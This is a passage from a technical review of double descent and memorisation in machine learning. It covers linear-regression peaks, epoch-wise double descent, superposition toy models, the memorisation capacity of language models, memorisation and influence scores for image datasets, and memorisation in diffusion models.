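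Nearly redundant examples like these are typical when n is close to d. With 1,000 dimensions and 100 examples, about 90% of a new example's squared length lies in directions not covered by the earlier examples. With 999 examples, only about 0.1% does. The last few examples therefore determine some of the weights from very weak evidence. Beyond 1,000 examples, each new example adds evidence in directions that are already covered, and label errors start to average out.

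The essay *Double Descent Demystified* expresses the same mechanism using the singular values of the training inputs, which measure how much the inputs vary in each direction. The noise part of the prediction error on a new input is the sum, over all directions r, of

(1/sᵣ) × (the new input's component along r) × (the unexplained part of the labels along r),

where sᵣ is the singular value. A tall peak needs all three factors: a small singular value, new inputs that vary in that direction, and labels that the best possible linear model cannot fully explain. The essay tests this on one artificial and three real datasets, including one of house prices in California. Removing any one factor shrank the peak or got rid of it. *A U-turn on Double Descent* includes a related result, that the peak cannot occur when the test inputs are the same as the training inputs.

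The unexplained part of the labels can be random noise, a nonlinear pattern that a linear model cannot represent, or the effect of an unrecorded input. A peak can therefore appear without label noise.

### What happens as the model grows

The same peak appears if the number of examples stays fixed and the number of weights grows. In the two-weight example, suppose we add a third weight and the training inputs become (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0.01, 1). The minimum-norm fit can now fit the faulty label by raising the third weight by about 0.1, instead of needing a weight of 10, and the prediction for (1, 1, 1) is wrong by only 0.1. *Ridge Regularization* (2020) shows this in an example with 100 training points. As the number of dimensions grows past 100, the training error stays at zero while the norm of the fit shrinks and its predictions improve.

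The peak does not always occur where the number of parameters equals the number of examples. Li and Sonthalia (2024), in *Least Squares Regression Can Exhibit Under-Parameterized Double Descent*, give two simple cases where it occurs with fewer parameters than examples. They suggest that its position depends on detailed properties of the data's covariance. Stephenson and Lee note that in linear models the second descent ends at some finite ratio of features to examples, after which test error rises as the number of features grows. The effective-complexity hypothesis does not predict this final rise, and researchers have not seen it in deep networks.

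Several papers argue that the conflict with classical statistics comes from using parameter counts to measure complexity. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) estimates how many parameters a network effectively uses on training inputs and on new ones. On CIFAR-10, it finds that bigger networks do not necessarily apply a more complex function to new inputs. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) reports that, among models with almost no training loss, a similar measure computed only from training data closely tracks test performance. Wilson adds that larger models past the peak can be more compressible. Replacing parameter counts with such measures is a reasonable way to reconcile the classical U-shaped curve with at least the second descent. It is less useful for predicting the curve, since someone has to train the network before measuring how complex its function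 is.

### A second descent during training

Stephenson and Lee built a linear model in which the test error can fall, rise and fall again during a single training run. It relies on the fact that gradient descent learns some directions faster than others. If the training inputs have variance v in some direction, then after t steps of size η the model has yet to learn a share

u = (1 − ηv)^t

of what the training labels imply about that direction. High-variance directions come first.

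They attach label noise only to directions with a variance of at least 1, which is the average, and leave the slower directions clean. The expected error from one direction is then

u² + (c/v)(1 − u)²,

where c is the strength of the noise, or zero in a slow direction. The first term is signal that the model has not learned yet, and it shrinks during training. The second is noise that the model has learned, and it grows.

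Take one fast direction with variance 4 and one slow direction with variance 0.04, which takes about 100 times as long to learn. Each contributes an error of 1 at the start. Adding the two formulas gives the following totals:

| Noise strength c | Start | First low point | Peak | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.00 | None | None | 0.05 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.31 | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 2.00 | 1.66 | 2.88 | 2.00 |

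In the middle row, the error first falls because the model learns the signal in the fast direction. It then rises as the model fits the noise in that direction. By then the model has learned less than 5% of the slow direction, and when it learns the rest, the error falls a second time. In the bottom row, there is so much noise in the fast direction that the second fall is smaller than the rise.

The full model has a whole range of variances, and Stephenson and Lee find four kinds of behaviour:

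| Test error during training | Best time to stop | When it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Falls throughout | At the end | Little noise |
| Falls, then rises and stays up | Early | More noise, with n well above or below d |
| Falls, rises, and falls below its first low point | At the end | Moderate noise, with n close to d |
| Falls, rises, and falls, but not below its first low point | Early | Heavy noise, with n close to d |

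The second descent occurs only when n is close to d, because otherwise no clean direction is learned slowly enough. With four times as many examples as dimensions, the variances in the training set range from about 0.25 to 2.25, so the slowest direction takes only nine times as long to learn as the fastest, and the two descents merge. With four times as many dimensions as examples, every direction with nonzero variance has at least average variance, so noise affects everything the model can learn.

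The location of the noise is a strong assumption, and it is nearly the opposite of Nakkiran's model, where the noise is spread evenly and does the most damage in directions with little variance. If those slow directions were equally noisy here, learning them would raise the test error late in training instead of lowering it. Stephenson and Lee say that both effects can occur together if noise affects the slow directions only weakly. The peak in model size and the peak in training time therefore do not have to share a cause, even in linear models.

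### The test on image networks

Stephenson and Lee then trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at four network widths. They relabelled up to 10% of the training images at random and averaged the results over ten random seeds.

With correct labels, test error fell throughout training at every width. The two narrower networks showed little or no double descent at any noise level. The two wider ones, including the standard network, showed a small bump at 2.5% label noise, about as large as the ordinary jitter in test error. At higher noise levels, they showed a clear second descent. For the standard network, training to the end gave the lowest test error up to about 5% noise. At 10%, test error was lower at its first low point than at the end of training, so it was better to stop early.

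This agrees with two predictions of the linear model: double descent requires a minimum amount of noise, and above a second noise level, stopping early gives better results than continuing to train. The model also predicts that sufficiently large networks should not show double descent, but the experiments did not confirm this. Stephenson and Lee suggest that their networks may have been too small.

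Two further experiments test the explanation more directly. The first used training images rebuilt from only the 100 directions, out of 3,072, in which the images vary most. The network could still fit these images, but the second descent disappeared. Test error rose, as expected if the deleted directions were slow to learn but informative. Deleting fine detail also changes much else about a photograph, so this result supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

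In the second, they trained a network normally and then replaced its last layer with an approximation of the weights it would reach after unlimited training. The double descent disappeared at every noise level from zero to 40%, and with noisy labels the test error was lower than after ordinary training. They point out that this contradicts the effective-complexity hypothesis, because the procedure passes the point where it can fit the whole training set and no peak appears. The hypothesis as they state it makes no exception for unusual procedures like this one. The runs on correct labels are also hard to reconcile with the hypothesis, because it doesn't require a minimum amount of noise.

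### Other accounts of the second descent

Heckel and Yilmaz (2020) explain the double descent curve in linear regression as a sum of several U-shaped curves, one for each group of features, that reach their low points at different times in training. Giving each feature a suitable learning rate lines up the low points and removes double descent. Pezeshki, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Scale Feature Learning Dynamics*, derive a similar result for inputs with two groups of features, one much stronger than the other. The model begins to overfit the strong features while it is only starting to fit the weak ones.

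Pezeshki and colleagues also explain how regularisation affects the curve. In their model, stopping gradient descent after t steps of size η has nearly the same effect as adding a penalty of strength 1/(ηt) on large weights, so a permanent penalty limits how far training can effectively go. They compared this with experiments on wide ResNet-18 networks, trained on CIFAR-10 with 15% label noise. With a strong penalty, the networks learned the fast features without overfitting them. A medium penalty produced the classical U-shape, and a weak one produced the second descent.

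In these accounts of linear regression, how fast a model learns a feature depends only on how much the feature varies in the inputs. Olmin and Lindsten (2024), in *Towards Understanding Epoch-wise Double Descent in Two-layer Linear Neural Networks*, add a second layer of weights and find that learning speed can also depend on how strongly the feature relates to the output. When the starting weights are balanced, speed depends only on this relationship, as in Lampinen and Ganguli's work on deep linear networks. A model could therefore learn a feature slowly because it predicts little, even if it varies a lot, so we might not be able to tell from the inputs alone which features will cause a second descent.

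None of this explains how a network can predict well while it fits all the wrong labels. *Deep Exploration of Epoch-Wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (Kubo, Uda and Iida, 2026) looked for an explanation inside trained networks. The researchers gave 30% of the CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels and trained three fully connected networks, with seven, five and three layers of weights. The largest network went through three phases of training. For about 100 epochs it learned only the correctly labelled images. From then until about epoch 7,000 it also fitted the wrong labels, and the test loss rose. After that the test loss fell, even though the network now fitted the wrong labels well.

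Kubo and colleagues compared the network's average internal activity for correctly and incorrectly labelled training images of the same class, such as frogs labelled "frog" and frogs given another label. The two averages moved apart during training, most in the layers near the output. Test images that the network classified correctly produced activity close to that of the correctly labelled training images. This suggests that the network handled the wrong labels through a partly separate pathway, which new images mostly did not activate.

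However, the five-layer network's test loss never had a second descent, even though the network separated the two groups about as well and fitted the wrong labels equally closely. Separation is therefore not enough to produce a second descent. The three networks differ in both depth and number of weights, so we cannot tell from this experiment which of these makes the difference.

### From storing examples to storing features

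In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) found double descent as they varied the amount of data, even without label noise. Their toy model is small enough that one can draw what it has learned.

Each example is a list of 10,000 features. A feature is zero with probability 0.999 and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, so about ten features are active at a time. The researchers scale every example to length 1. The model compresses an example x into two numbers, h = Wx, and then tries to reconstruct it as

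x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

where b is a list of adjustable offsets. The correct output is the input itself, so no label can be wrong.

The two numbers for each example give a point in the plane, and the arrangement of these points depends on the size of the training set. With few examples, the model spaces the points evenly around a circle. It can treat each example as one unit because two examples share an active feature only about 1% of the time. With ten examples, the match between an example's point and itself is 1, and the match with its nearest neighbours is cos 36° ≈ 0.81. The offsets can cancel any match up to 0.81, leaving only the correct example in the output. With perfect numerical precision, the model could store any number of non-overlapping examples in this way.

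With a very large training set, the model arranges features instead, placing five of the 10,000 at the corners of a pentagon and largely ignoring the others. It stores more features than it has dimensions, which is called *superposition*.

To follow the change from one arrangement to the other, Henighan and colleagues measure how much of the plane each training example takes up:

Dᵢ = |hᵢ|² / Σⱼ (ĥᵢ · hⱼ)²,

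where hᵢ is the point for example i, ĥᵢ is the same vector scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all the training examples. For T examples in a regular polygon this is 2/T. They use the same formula for features. In small datasets the examples follow the 2/T rule and the features take up very little of the plane. In large ones, the five chosen features take up most of it. In between, the arrangement is messy and neither scores highly, and the average test loss over four random datasets has a clear bump.

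The bump occurs only if the model has some error it cannot avoid, which here comes from compressing 10,000 features into two numbers. This resembles the third factor in linear regression, where the model cannot represent part of the labels. "Noise" here therefore means the model's limits, whereas in Stephenson and Lee's model it means wrong labels.

The improvement after the bump is tiny. A model that always output zeros would have a test loss of exactly 1, and the loss at the peak was about 1.01. Each feature accounts for about one ten-thousandth of the total, so even perfect reconstruction of five features would lower the loss by only 0.0005. The two-dimensional version therefore shows the change of strategy well, but it is not good for judging how much the change helps. Henighan and colleagues also varied the number of hidden dimensions, and again found regions where a bigger model or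 more data raised the test loss. The results were sensitive to weight decay and the length of training.

### Replications and the rule of ten appearances

Henighan and colleagues published their paper with comments from two outside researchers who had repeated the work. One of them, Marius Hobbhahn, used a tenth as many features and made them less sparse. He found the same kinds of arrangement and the same double descent. He also saw double descent with other loss functions and when he added a ReLU between the layers.

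Adam Jermyn reproduced the three regimes using the original settings, but with different numbers:

| | Original | Jermyn's replication |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset size where the messy regime begins | About 700 | About 100 |
| Dataset size where the model learns general features | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Highest test loss in between | About 1.01 | Up to 5,000 |

Nobody has found the cause. Henighan and colleagues suspect an unnoticed difference in training settings, and say they care more that the transition exists than where it occurs. That seems fair for the first two rows, but the third is harder to dismiss, because a test loss of 5,000 means wildly wrong outputs, while a loss of 1.01 is barely worse than outputting nothing.

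Jermyn also considered two explanations for when the model starts to learn general features. The first was that the model runs out of room for individual examples, perhaps because weight decay keeps its weights small. Stronger weight decay should then make the change happen with fewer examples, but varying it made no difference. The second was that each feature has to appear several times, in different combinations, before the model can distinguish it from the features around it. When Jermyn varied how often features appear, the models learned general features once each had appeared roughly ten times in the dataset. At the original frequency of one in 1,000, that takes about 10,000 examples, which is between the two figures in the table.

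Shen and colleagues' result about rare features also depends on how many times a feature appears, not on its share of the data. Jermyn's rule is less tidy for models with more hidden dimensions, so the constant ten may not hold elsewhere.

In a last experiment, Jermyn repeated one example five times in a dataset of 30,000. The model stored that example as a unit alongside four general features, in place of the fifth. Repeating an example only two or three times did not have this effect.

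### Capacity in language models

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) looked for the same transition in transformers, the networks behind current language models. They measured memorisation as the number of bits a trained model saves when compressing its training data, beyond what general knowledge of that kind of data would save.

They first trained on random sequences of 64 symbols from an alphabet of 2,048. Because the sequences are random, a model can only memorise them. Each symbol carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704. As the datasets grew, the number of memorised bits rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a million parameters could hold about 5,100 sequences. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

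The figure probably depends on the model and the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) finds about 0.78 bits per parameter in much smaller transformers, also trained on random data.

Once Morris and colleagues knew the model's capacity, they could compare it with the size of each dataset in the same unit. On both random sequences and real web text, test loss rose as the dataset approached the model's capacity and fell quickly once the dataset exceeded it. They suggest that a model with no room left to store examples individually has to share information between them, and that this sharing leads to generalisation.

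Random sequences have no patterns in common, so no model can predict new ones better than chance. A second descent on such data can only mean that an overloaded model becomes less confident in its wrong answers. Only the experiment on text can show a change from memorising to learning something general.

Their explanation also resembles the one that Jermyn's weight-decay test counted against. That test is not decisive, because weight decay changes capacity only indirectly. In Morris and colleagues' experiments, the transition also moved with the size of the model, which would not be expected if it depended only on a fixed number of appearances per feature. But they observed where the transition happens and did not test whether a lack of space causes it. Both accounts could be partly right if a model needs enough examples to identify a feature and also some pressure to stop storing examples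 one by one.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a 2024 model of this size that trained on about 7 terabytes of text, roughly 2,000 times as much. Such a model is far beyond the peak for most of its training. This may be one reason why, as *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) observes, studies of how language models improve with scale generally do not show double descent. Another possible reason, according to that paper, is that early stopping and similar methods remove the peak.

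### When the second descent ends too high

Making a model bigger past the peak in test error does not always improve it. *Diffusion models* generate images by learning to remove noise. Engineers add random noise to each training image many times, and the network learns to predict the added noise. This is a regression problem, and large networks often overfit benignly in regression, but large diffusion models that train for too long reproduce their training images.

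Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, explain this with a solvable two-layer model and with image networks of 29,000 to 240 million parameters trained on small photographs of faces. Suppose the network sees each of n images with m different draws of noise. In the solvable model, the test loss peaks when the network's size is proportional to n × m, instead of n as in ordinary regression. But the loss starts to rise at a much smaller size, proportional to n. Since m is typically in the thousands, real diffusion models fall in the wide range of sizes where the loss is still rising towards its peak.

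The error falls a second time but levels off above its first low point. In linear regression, growing past the peak lets the model fit the noise with smaller weights, which harms its predictions less. The same thing happens in a diffusion model, but there it improves the network at the wrong task, removing noise from its own training images. The better the network does this, the closer it comes to a function that pulls every noisy picture back towards one of those images. The error from random variation between training runs shrinks, while the systematic error from copying the training set keeps growing.

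Regularisation removes both the peak and the high plateau. With early stopping, Urfin and colleagues' largest networks did better than unregularised networks of any size.

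## Which examples do real networks memorise?

Feldman's long-tail theory predicts that many of the labels a network memorises belong to rare but valid examples, and that memorising one of these helps the network classify new images of the same kind. Feldman and Zhang ran the first direct test of this. In CIFAR-100 they found about a thousand cases in which memorising one training image helped the network classify one test image. Removing those training images lowered test accuracy by 2.5 percentage points.

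### Scoring every example at once

Feldman and Zhang estimated memorisation scores from networks trained on random 70% samples of the data. They trained 4,000 networks each for CIFAR-100 and MNIST, and 2,000 for ImageNet. About 2,800 of the CIFAR-100 networks were trained on any given image and about 1,200 weren't, which gives each score a standard error below 0.02.

The same networks also give the *influence* of a training image on a test image, which is how much more often networks classify the test image correctly when trained with that training image than without it.

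On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 images, or 36%, scored above 0.25. High scores were much rarer on MNIST, whose digits vary little and have thousands of examples each. The scores probably overstate memorisation on the full datasets a little, because a 70% sample contains a larger share of singletons. Networks with other designs memorised much the same images if they were about equally accurate.

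### What the memorised images are worth

Removing the 32% of ImageNet images with the highest memorisation scores lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 2.6. So the memorised images contribute more to test accuracy than average, even though many of them are outliers or mislabelled. But the difference is small, and deleting an image also removes whatever else the network learned from it about its class. Xu and Chen's removal experiments have the same weakness.

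Feldman and Zhang used influence scores for a more specific test. They looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-influence pairs | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test images in those pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
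| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test images with only one such training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

They then retrained networks on CIFAR-100 without the training images in these pairs, which make up at most 2% of the training set. Accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 test images in the pairs, it fell from 72% to 45%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 percentage points lost overall. The removed images had therefore helped the network classify the test images they were paired with and almost no others. Feldman's model predicts this effect for the only training example of a rare kind.

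Some of the pairs are artefacts. When the influence was above 0.4, the two images were nearly always close duplicates or photographs from the same shoot, which are common in CIFAR-100. More than 80% of the pairs had a lower influence, and in most of those the images looked alike but did not come from the same shoot. Feldman and Zhang also chose the training images by their effect on this particular test set. On a fresh test set, removing the same images would reduce accuracy less, and other memorised images would matter instead.

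The experiment is good evidence for coupling, the assumption that a label memorised for one example carries over to others of its kind, but it does not measure how common the kinds are. As a rough check, if each of the 18,099 memorised images in CIFAR-100 represented a kind as common as the average singleton in Feldman's Zipf example, about 2,000 test images would belong to those kinds. Feldman and Zhang found 888. The rest of the memorised images may be outliers, or their influence may be too weak to detect. The experiment also doesn't show that a learner *has* to memorise useless examples to keep the useful ones. The theorem covers the case where a network is trained on an atypical image but doesn't memorise it, and the experiment included no such network.

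*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) repeated the removal experiment on three language tasks, using an estimate of memorisation that needs less compute. Removing the most memorised examples again lowered test performance markedly more than removing random examples did.

### A cheaper score from the shape of the loss

Few researchers can train thousands of networks to score one dataset. In *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023) proposed a score that needs only one network and measures how sharply the loss curves around a training image. They nudge every pixel up or down by a tiny amount, record how much the gradient of the loss changes, and average the squared change over several random nudges and all the epochs of training. Curvature should be low for an image in the middle of its class, because small changes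 to it make little difference, and high for an image surrounded by examples of another class, because the network has to bend its decision boundary around it.

The images with the highest curvature were a mixture of rare, ambiguous and mislabelled ones, much like those at the top of Feldman and Zhang's ranking. Garg and colleagues report a cosine similarity of 0.82 between the curvature and memorisation scores on CIFAR-100, and 0.90 on the 5,000 most memorised images. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because both scores are positive. A method that gave every image the same score would have a cosine similarity close to 1 on those 5,000 images, whose memorisation scores are all high. *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* (2024) gives better evidence. It groups images by memorisation score and finds that the highest curvature in each group rises steadily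 with the score, on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

Another score computed from a single network gives a similar result. Ren, Luo and Li (2026), in *APEX*, add random noise to a network's internal activity and measure how much it takes to change the network's answer. Images with high memorisation scores need less noise.

Curvature also identifies mislabelled images. When Garg and colleagues changed 1% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a mislabelled image had higher curvature than a correctly labelled one 97% of the time. With 10% of the labels changed, this fell to 93%, about the same as for a method designed to find label errors.

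Garg and colleagues' most useful discovery was that the datasets contain duplicate images with different labels. Of the 60 CIFAR-100 images with the highest curvature, 36 belonged to such pairs, with labels such as "girl" and "baby". Feldman and Zhang's scores had not singled these out. Garg and colleagues suggest that the networks behind those scores had not trained long enough to memorise them. A simpler reason is that no network can fit both labels if the copies are identical, so with random 70% samples the pair's average score can't exceed about 0.65.

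### Mislabelled examples are easier to forget

Neither score separates atypical examples from mislabelled ones, and D'souza and colleagues found that plain training didn't separate them well either. Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, separated the two by tracking what a network forgets. They split a training set in half and trained a network on the first half until it fit every label. They then continued training on the second half alone and recorded when the network began to misclassify each example from the first half.

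The network forgot mislabelled examples quickly and rare ones slowly. In a set of film reviews, the sentences it forgot first included "Lacks depth", which an annotator had marked as positive. When 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10 were wrong, the network forgot a mislabelled image sooner than a correctly labelled one about 94% of the time. Learning time was a much worse guide, since the network had learned the mislabelled image later only 74% of the time. The network's average confidence in each label during the first round of training also worked well, as it was lower for the mislabelled image 95% of the time.

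The pattern was reversed for rare examples. Maini and colleagues built classes from five kinds of photograph, with between 32 and 500 examples of each kind. The network learned the rarer kinds later, but how soon it forgot an image had little to do with how rare its kind was. An image that a network learns late and forgets slowly is therefore more likely to be rare than mislabelled.

They explain this with a linear classifier on signal-and-noise data, in which each kind of example has its own signal vector, perpendicular to the others. A mislabelled example usually belongs to a common kind, so the second half of the data contains many correctly labelled examples of that kind, and training on them pushes the classifier back towards the correct label. The second half contains no other examples of a rare example's kind, so training on it doesn't consistently push against the rare example's label.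 The classifier's answer for that example drifts only because of accidental overlaps between noise vectors. With unlimited training, the classifier eventually forgets both mislabelled and rare examples.

An experiment on photographs found an exception that the same reasoning predicts. A network trained to tell horses from aeroplanes quickly forgot aeroplanes on green backgrounds and horses on blue ones. The labels were correct, but the network had come to rely on the background, so training on the second half of the data moved its predictions away from these labels, just as it does with wrong labels.

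Removing the images that the network learned last reduced accuracy more than removing images at random, as Feldman would predict. Removing the images it forgot first reduced accuracy less, and raised it when the data contained wrong labels.

### Where in the network the memorising happens

Zhang and colleagues' networks fitted random labels without data augmentation, which most engineers use. Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) added augmentation in *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*. They trained an encoder (a ResNet-18 without its final layer) followed by a small two-layer network, the projector, on CIFAR-10 with completely random labels. In every epoch they cropped, flipped, recoloured and blended the images in new ways. The network still learned to give every original image its random label.

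They then discarded the projector and tested what the encoder had learned. For each test image, they found the 20 training images with the most similar encoder output and took a vote among their *true* labels. This gave the right class 76.2% of the time. An untrained encoder scored 40.6%, and one trained on random labels without augmentation scored 12.4%, barely better than guessing. An encoder trained on true labels with augmentation scored 91.3%.

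Feature learning and memorisation took place in different layers. The encoder's layers carried almost no information about the random labels, while the projector's layers predicted those labels well but had lost the information about the true classes.

Anagnostidis and colleagues attribute this to the network's limited capacity. Augmentation turns each image into a huge number of inputs, too many for the network to memorise one by one. The network can fit them only by treating all the versions of an image as nearly the same, and features that survive cropping and recolouring tend to be useful for recognising objects. When the researchers gave each altered copy its own random label, the network could not fit them all once there were enough copies.

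Augmentation does not help simply because all the versions of an image have the same true class. When the altered copies of each of 1,000 images were replaced with 50 different photographs of the same true class, all with the original image's random label, the encoder's score dropped from 54.7% to 12.4%. Photographs of different cats have much less in common than two crops of one cat photograph, so the network went back to memorising them separately.

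An earlier experiment by Feldman and Zhang seems to contradict the result about layers. They trained one ResNet-50 on all of CIFAR-100, froze all but the last layer, and retrained that layer on random subsets. Only 38 images then had a memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when the whole network was trained on the subsets. The frozen layers had already been trained on every image and placed the atypical ones near others of their class, so the last layer could label them without having been trained on them. Feldman and Zhang conclude that most memorising happens before the last layer.

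But both results could well be right. The projector has a hidden layer, which Feldman and Zhang's method would have frozen along with the encoder. The labels are different too. An encoder can learn to group a cat in a laundry basket with other cats because they have something in common, while an image with a random label has nothing in common with the others that got the same label.

### Diffusion models copy common examples first

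Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, report what looks like the opposite of what the long-tail account predicts. They trained diffusion models on 20,000 distinct artificial strings. A set of rules builds each string by expanding symbols into pairs of smaller symbols, and some rules are much more common than others. A string counts as common if common rules produced it.

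The models first generated new strings that obeyed the rules, and later began to copy the training set. At each checkpoint the researchers generated 100,000 strings and noted which training strings appeared for the first time. On average, common strings appeared earlier. Before the models copied whole strings, they overproduced common fragments. The same thing happened with 10,000 photographs of faces, where the team estimated how common each face was from 40 attributes such as baldness or lipstick. The models also took longer to memorise datasets with heavier tails.

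Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues present this as settling whether models memorise common or atypical examples first. It is strong evidence about verbatim copying by diffusion models. It does not contradict Feldman and Zhang, because the two teams measure different things.

Suppose a model that has learned only the rules would generate one common string once in 100 million samples and one rare string once in 10 billion. A string needs a probability of roughly one in 100,000 to show up among 100,000 samples, so training must make the common string 1,000 times as likely and the rare string 100,000 times as likely. The rare string can therefore appear later even if training on it changed the model more.

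A score like Feldman's would measure the change that comes from training on an example. In *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026) define such a score for diffusion models as an example's log probability when the model trains on it minus its log probability when the model doesn't. In the string example, the common string would score 6.9 when it first appears and the rare string 11.5. Sule and colleagues do not test whether rare images score higher. The only images they left out when retraining models were the ten most heavily memorised. They also found that an individual image's curvature does not predict how often a diffusion model copies it.

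The results on timing agree, since Maini and colleagues' classifiers also learned common kinds of example before rare ones. Learning a common example early doesn't count as memorising in a classifier, because other examples of the same kind would have taught it the same label. But a diffusion model that reproduces a whole photograph has stored far more than a label, including details that other typical photographs don't supply. So a generator can memorise even a typical example, and removing duplicates from the training set doesn't prevent this.

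In *From Modes to Memories*, López Amado, Fumero and Locatello (2026) show directly that a diffusion model can store an image it practically never generates. They took images from four sources, added between one and 32 copies of each image to 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, and trained diffusion models on the combined set. Among 100,000 generated samples, an added image appeared only if the training set contained at least about eight copies of it, whatever its source.

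The team also tested which images the model had stored, without generating new samples. They gave the model an image, had it repeatedly remove noise from its own output at a fixed noise setting, and checked whether the image survived. The highest setting at which an image survives is its *critical scale*. The critical scale revealed that the model had trained on an ordinary photograph only if the training data held at least about eight copies. For coloured handwritten digits, which look nothing like the rest of the data, one copy was enough. The test detected 88% of the added digits that never appeared among the generated samples, with a false alarm rate of 5%.

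For an idealised model that fits its training data exactly, López Amado and colleagues derive the reason. If an example makes up a small share θ of the data and lies at distance d from everything else, its critical scale is about

d / √(2 ln(1/θ)).

Doubling an image's distance from other images doubles the critical scale, while doubling its number of copies raises the scale by only a few percent. How often a model generates the image depends on its share of the data, not on that distance. A model can therefore store an isolated image easily but rarely generate it.

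The digits, however, are extreme outliers. Photographs from CIFAR-100 classes absent from CIFAR-10 better match Feldman's atypical examples, and for them the test again needed about eight copies. The experiment explains how a model can store an image without copying it, but it doesn't show that diffusion models store mildly atypical photographs more readily than common ones.

### Rare and common text

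Language models show a similar split between text they can reproduce and text they had to memorise. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) finds that the sequences models fail to reproduce tend to contain less frequent tokens (words or pieces of words), with exceptions in both directions. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) looked at passages of at least 50 tokens that the language model Comma copied from its training data without any prompt. In 40% of these passages, the opening 50 tokens occurred at least 100 times in the training data, but in 18% they occurred only once.

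Measures that discount what a model could have guessed anyway give unusual text higher scores. Morris and colleagues trained a small model on about 65,000 English sequences and found that those with a larger number of rare words were more memorised. Seventeen of the twenty most memorised sequences contained text in other languages, such as Japanese or Hebrew. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) divides the probability of a continuation after its original opening by its probability without that opening. Web addresses, niche topics and odd formatting scored highly, but so did boilerplate such as terms and conditions, which appears word for word on many websites. "Rare" therefore has to mean either unusual or seldom repeated, since text can be one without the other.

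*Memory Dial* (2026) compares the memorisation of common and rare text, using a training method with a setting that increases the pressure to memorise. With the setting at zero, the loss on the second part of a passage was 32.4 for common text and 36.8 for rare text. As the pressure rose, the loss on rare text fell by 7.1, more than on common text, but rare text remained harder to recall. Rare text also had more room to improve, so the larger fall in loss may not mean that the model memorises it more readily.

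## How far do the models' assumptions match realistic training?

Feldman and Zhang studied deep networks trained on photographs. The theorems about gradient descent in signal-and-noise models cover much simpler cases. Kou and colleagues, for example, assume at least about n² dimensions for n training examples, one fixed signal in a patch of its own, and Gaussian noise. They train only the first of two layers, start from very small weights, and run gradient descent on the whole training set until the loss is close to zero. Theorists have since relaxed most of these assumptions, usually one or two at a time. Some of the assumptions only make the proofs easier, but others determine whether fitting wrong labels does any harm.

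### Nearly perpendicular noise

Memorised noise vectors interfere with each other slightly because they are not quite perpendicular. If all the overlaps had the same sign, they would add up to n/√d, which is small only if d is much larger than n². A proof has to allow for something close to this case, because the trained coefficients depend on the noise vectors, so we can't assume the signs are independent.

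Ignoring constants and logarithms, the theorem requires the data to have at least n² dimensions, where n is the number of training images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so n² is 2.5 billion. Each image has only 3,072 numbers, which is too few by a factor of about 800,000, even without the constants and logarithms. With 3,072 dimensions, the condition allows about 55 images.

If the overlaps had random signs, they would add up to only about √(n/d), and d would only have to exceed n. CIFAR-10 does not meet this condition either. With n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, √(n/d) is about 4, so the interference would be four times as strong as an image's own memorised noise, even if every pixel were an independent random number. Zhang and colleagues' networks still fitted random labels on these images, so nearly perpendicular pixel noise cannot explain how they did it.

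The n² requirement is probably not essential. *Benign overfitting in leaky ReLU networks with moderate input dimension* (2024) proves benign overfitting when d is only a constant multiple of n, by using the singular values of all the noise vectors together instead of bounding each overlap separately. Glasgow and colleagues' margin result also needs d to be only a constant multiple of n. But the leaky ReLU proof requires that a flat boundary separate the two training classes, including the mislabelled examples, and it doesn't cover data with many more examples than dimensions.

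### Effective dimension and learned representations

One reply is that the number of pixels is the wrong thing to count. Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik (2025), in *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification*, give a measure that allows for noise with unequal variances in different directions. Squaring it gives an effective dimension:

(sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances).

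This equals d when all the variances are equal and is smaller otherwise. If half of the variance in a set of 3,072-pixel images lies in ten directions and the rest is spread evenly over the others, the effective dimension is about 40. The n² condition then allows about six images instead of 55, so this correction makes the mismatch worse for raw pixels.

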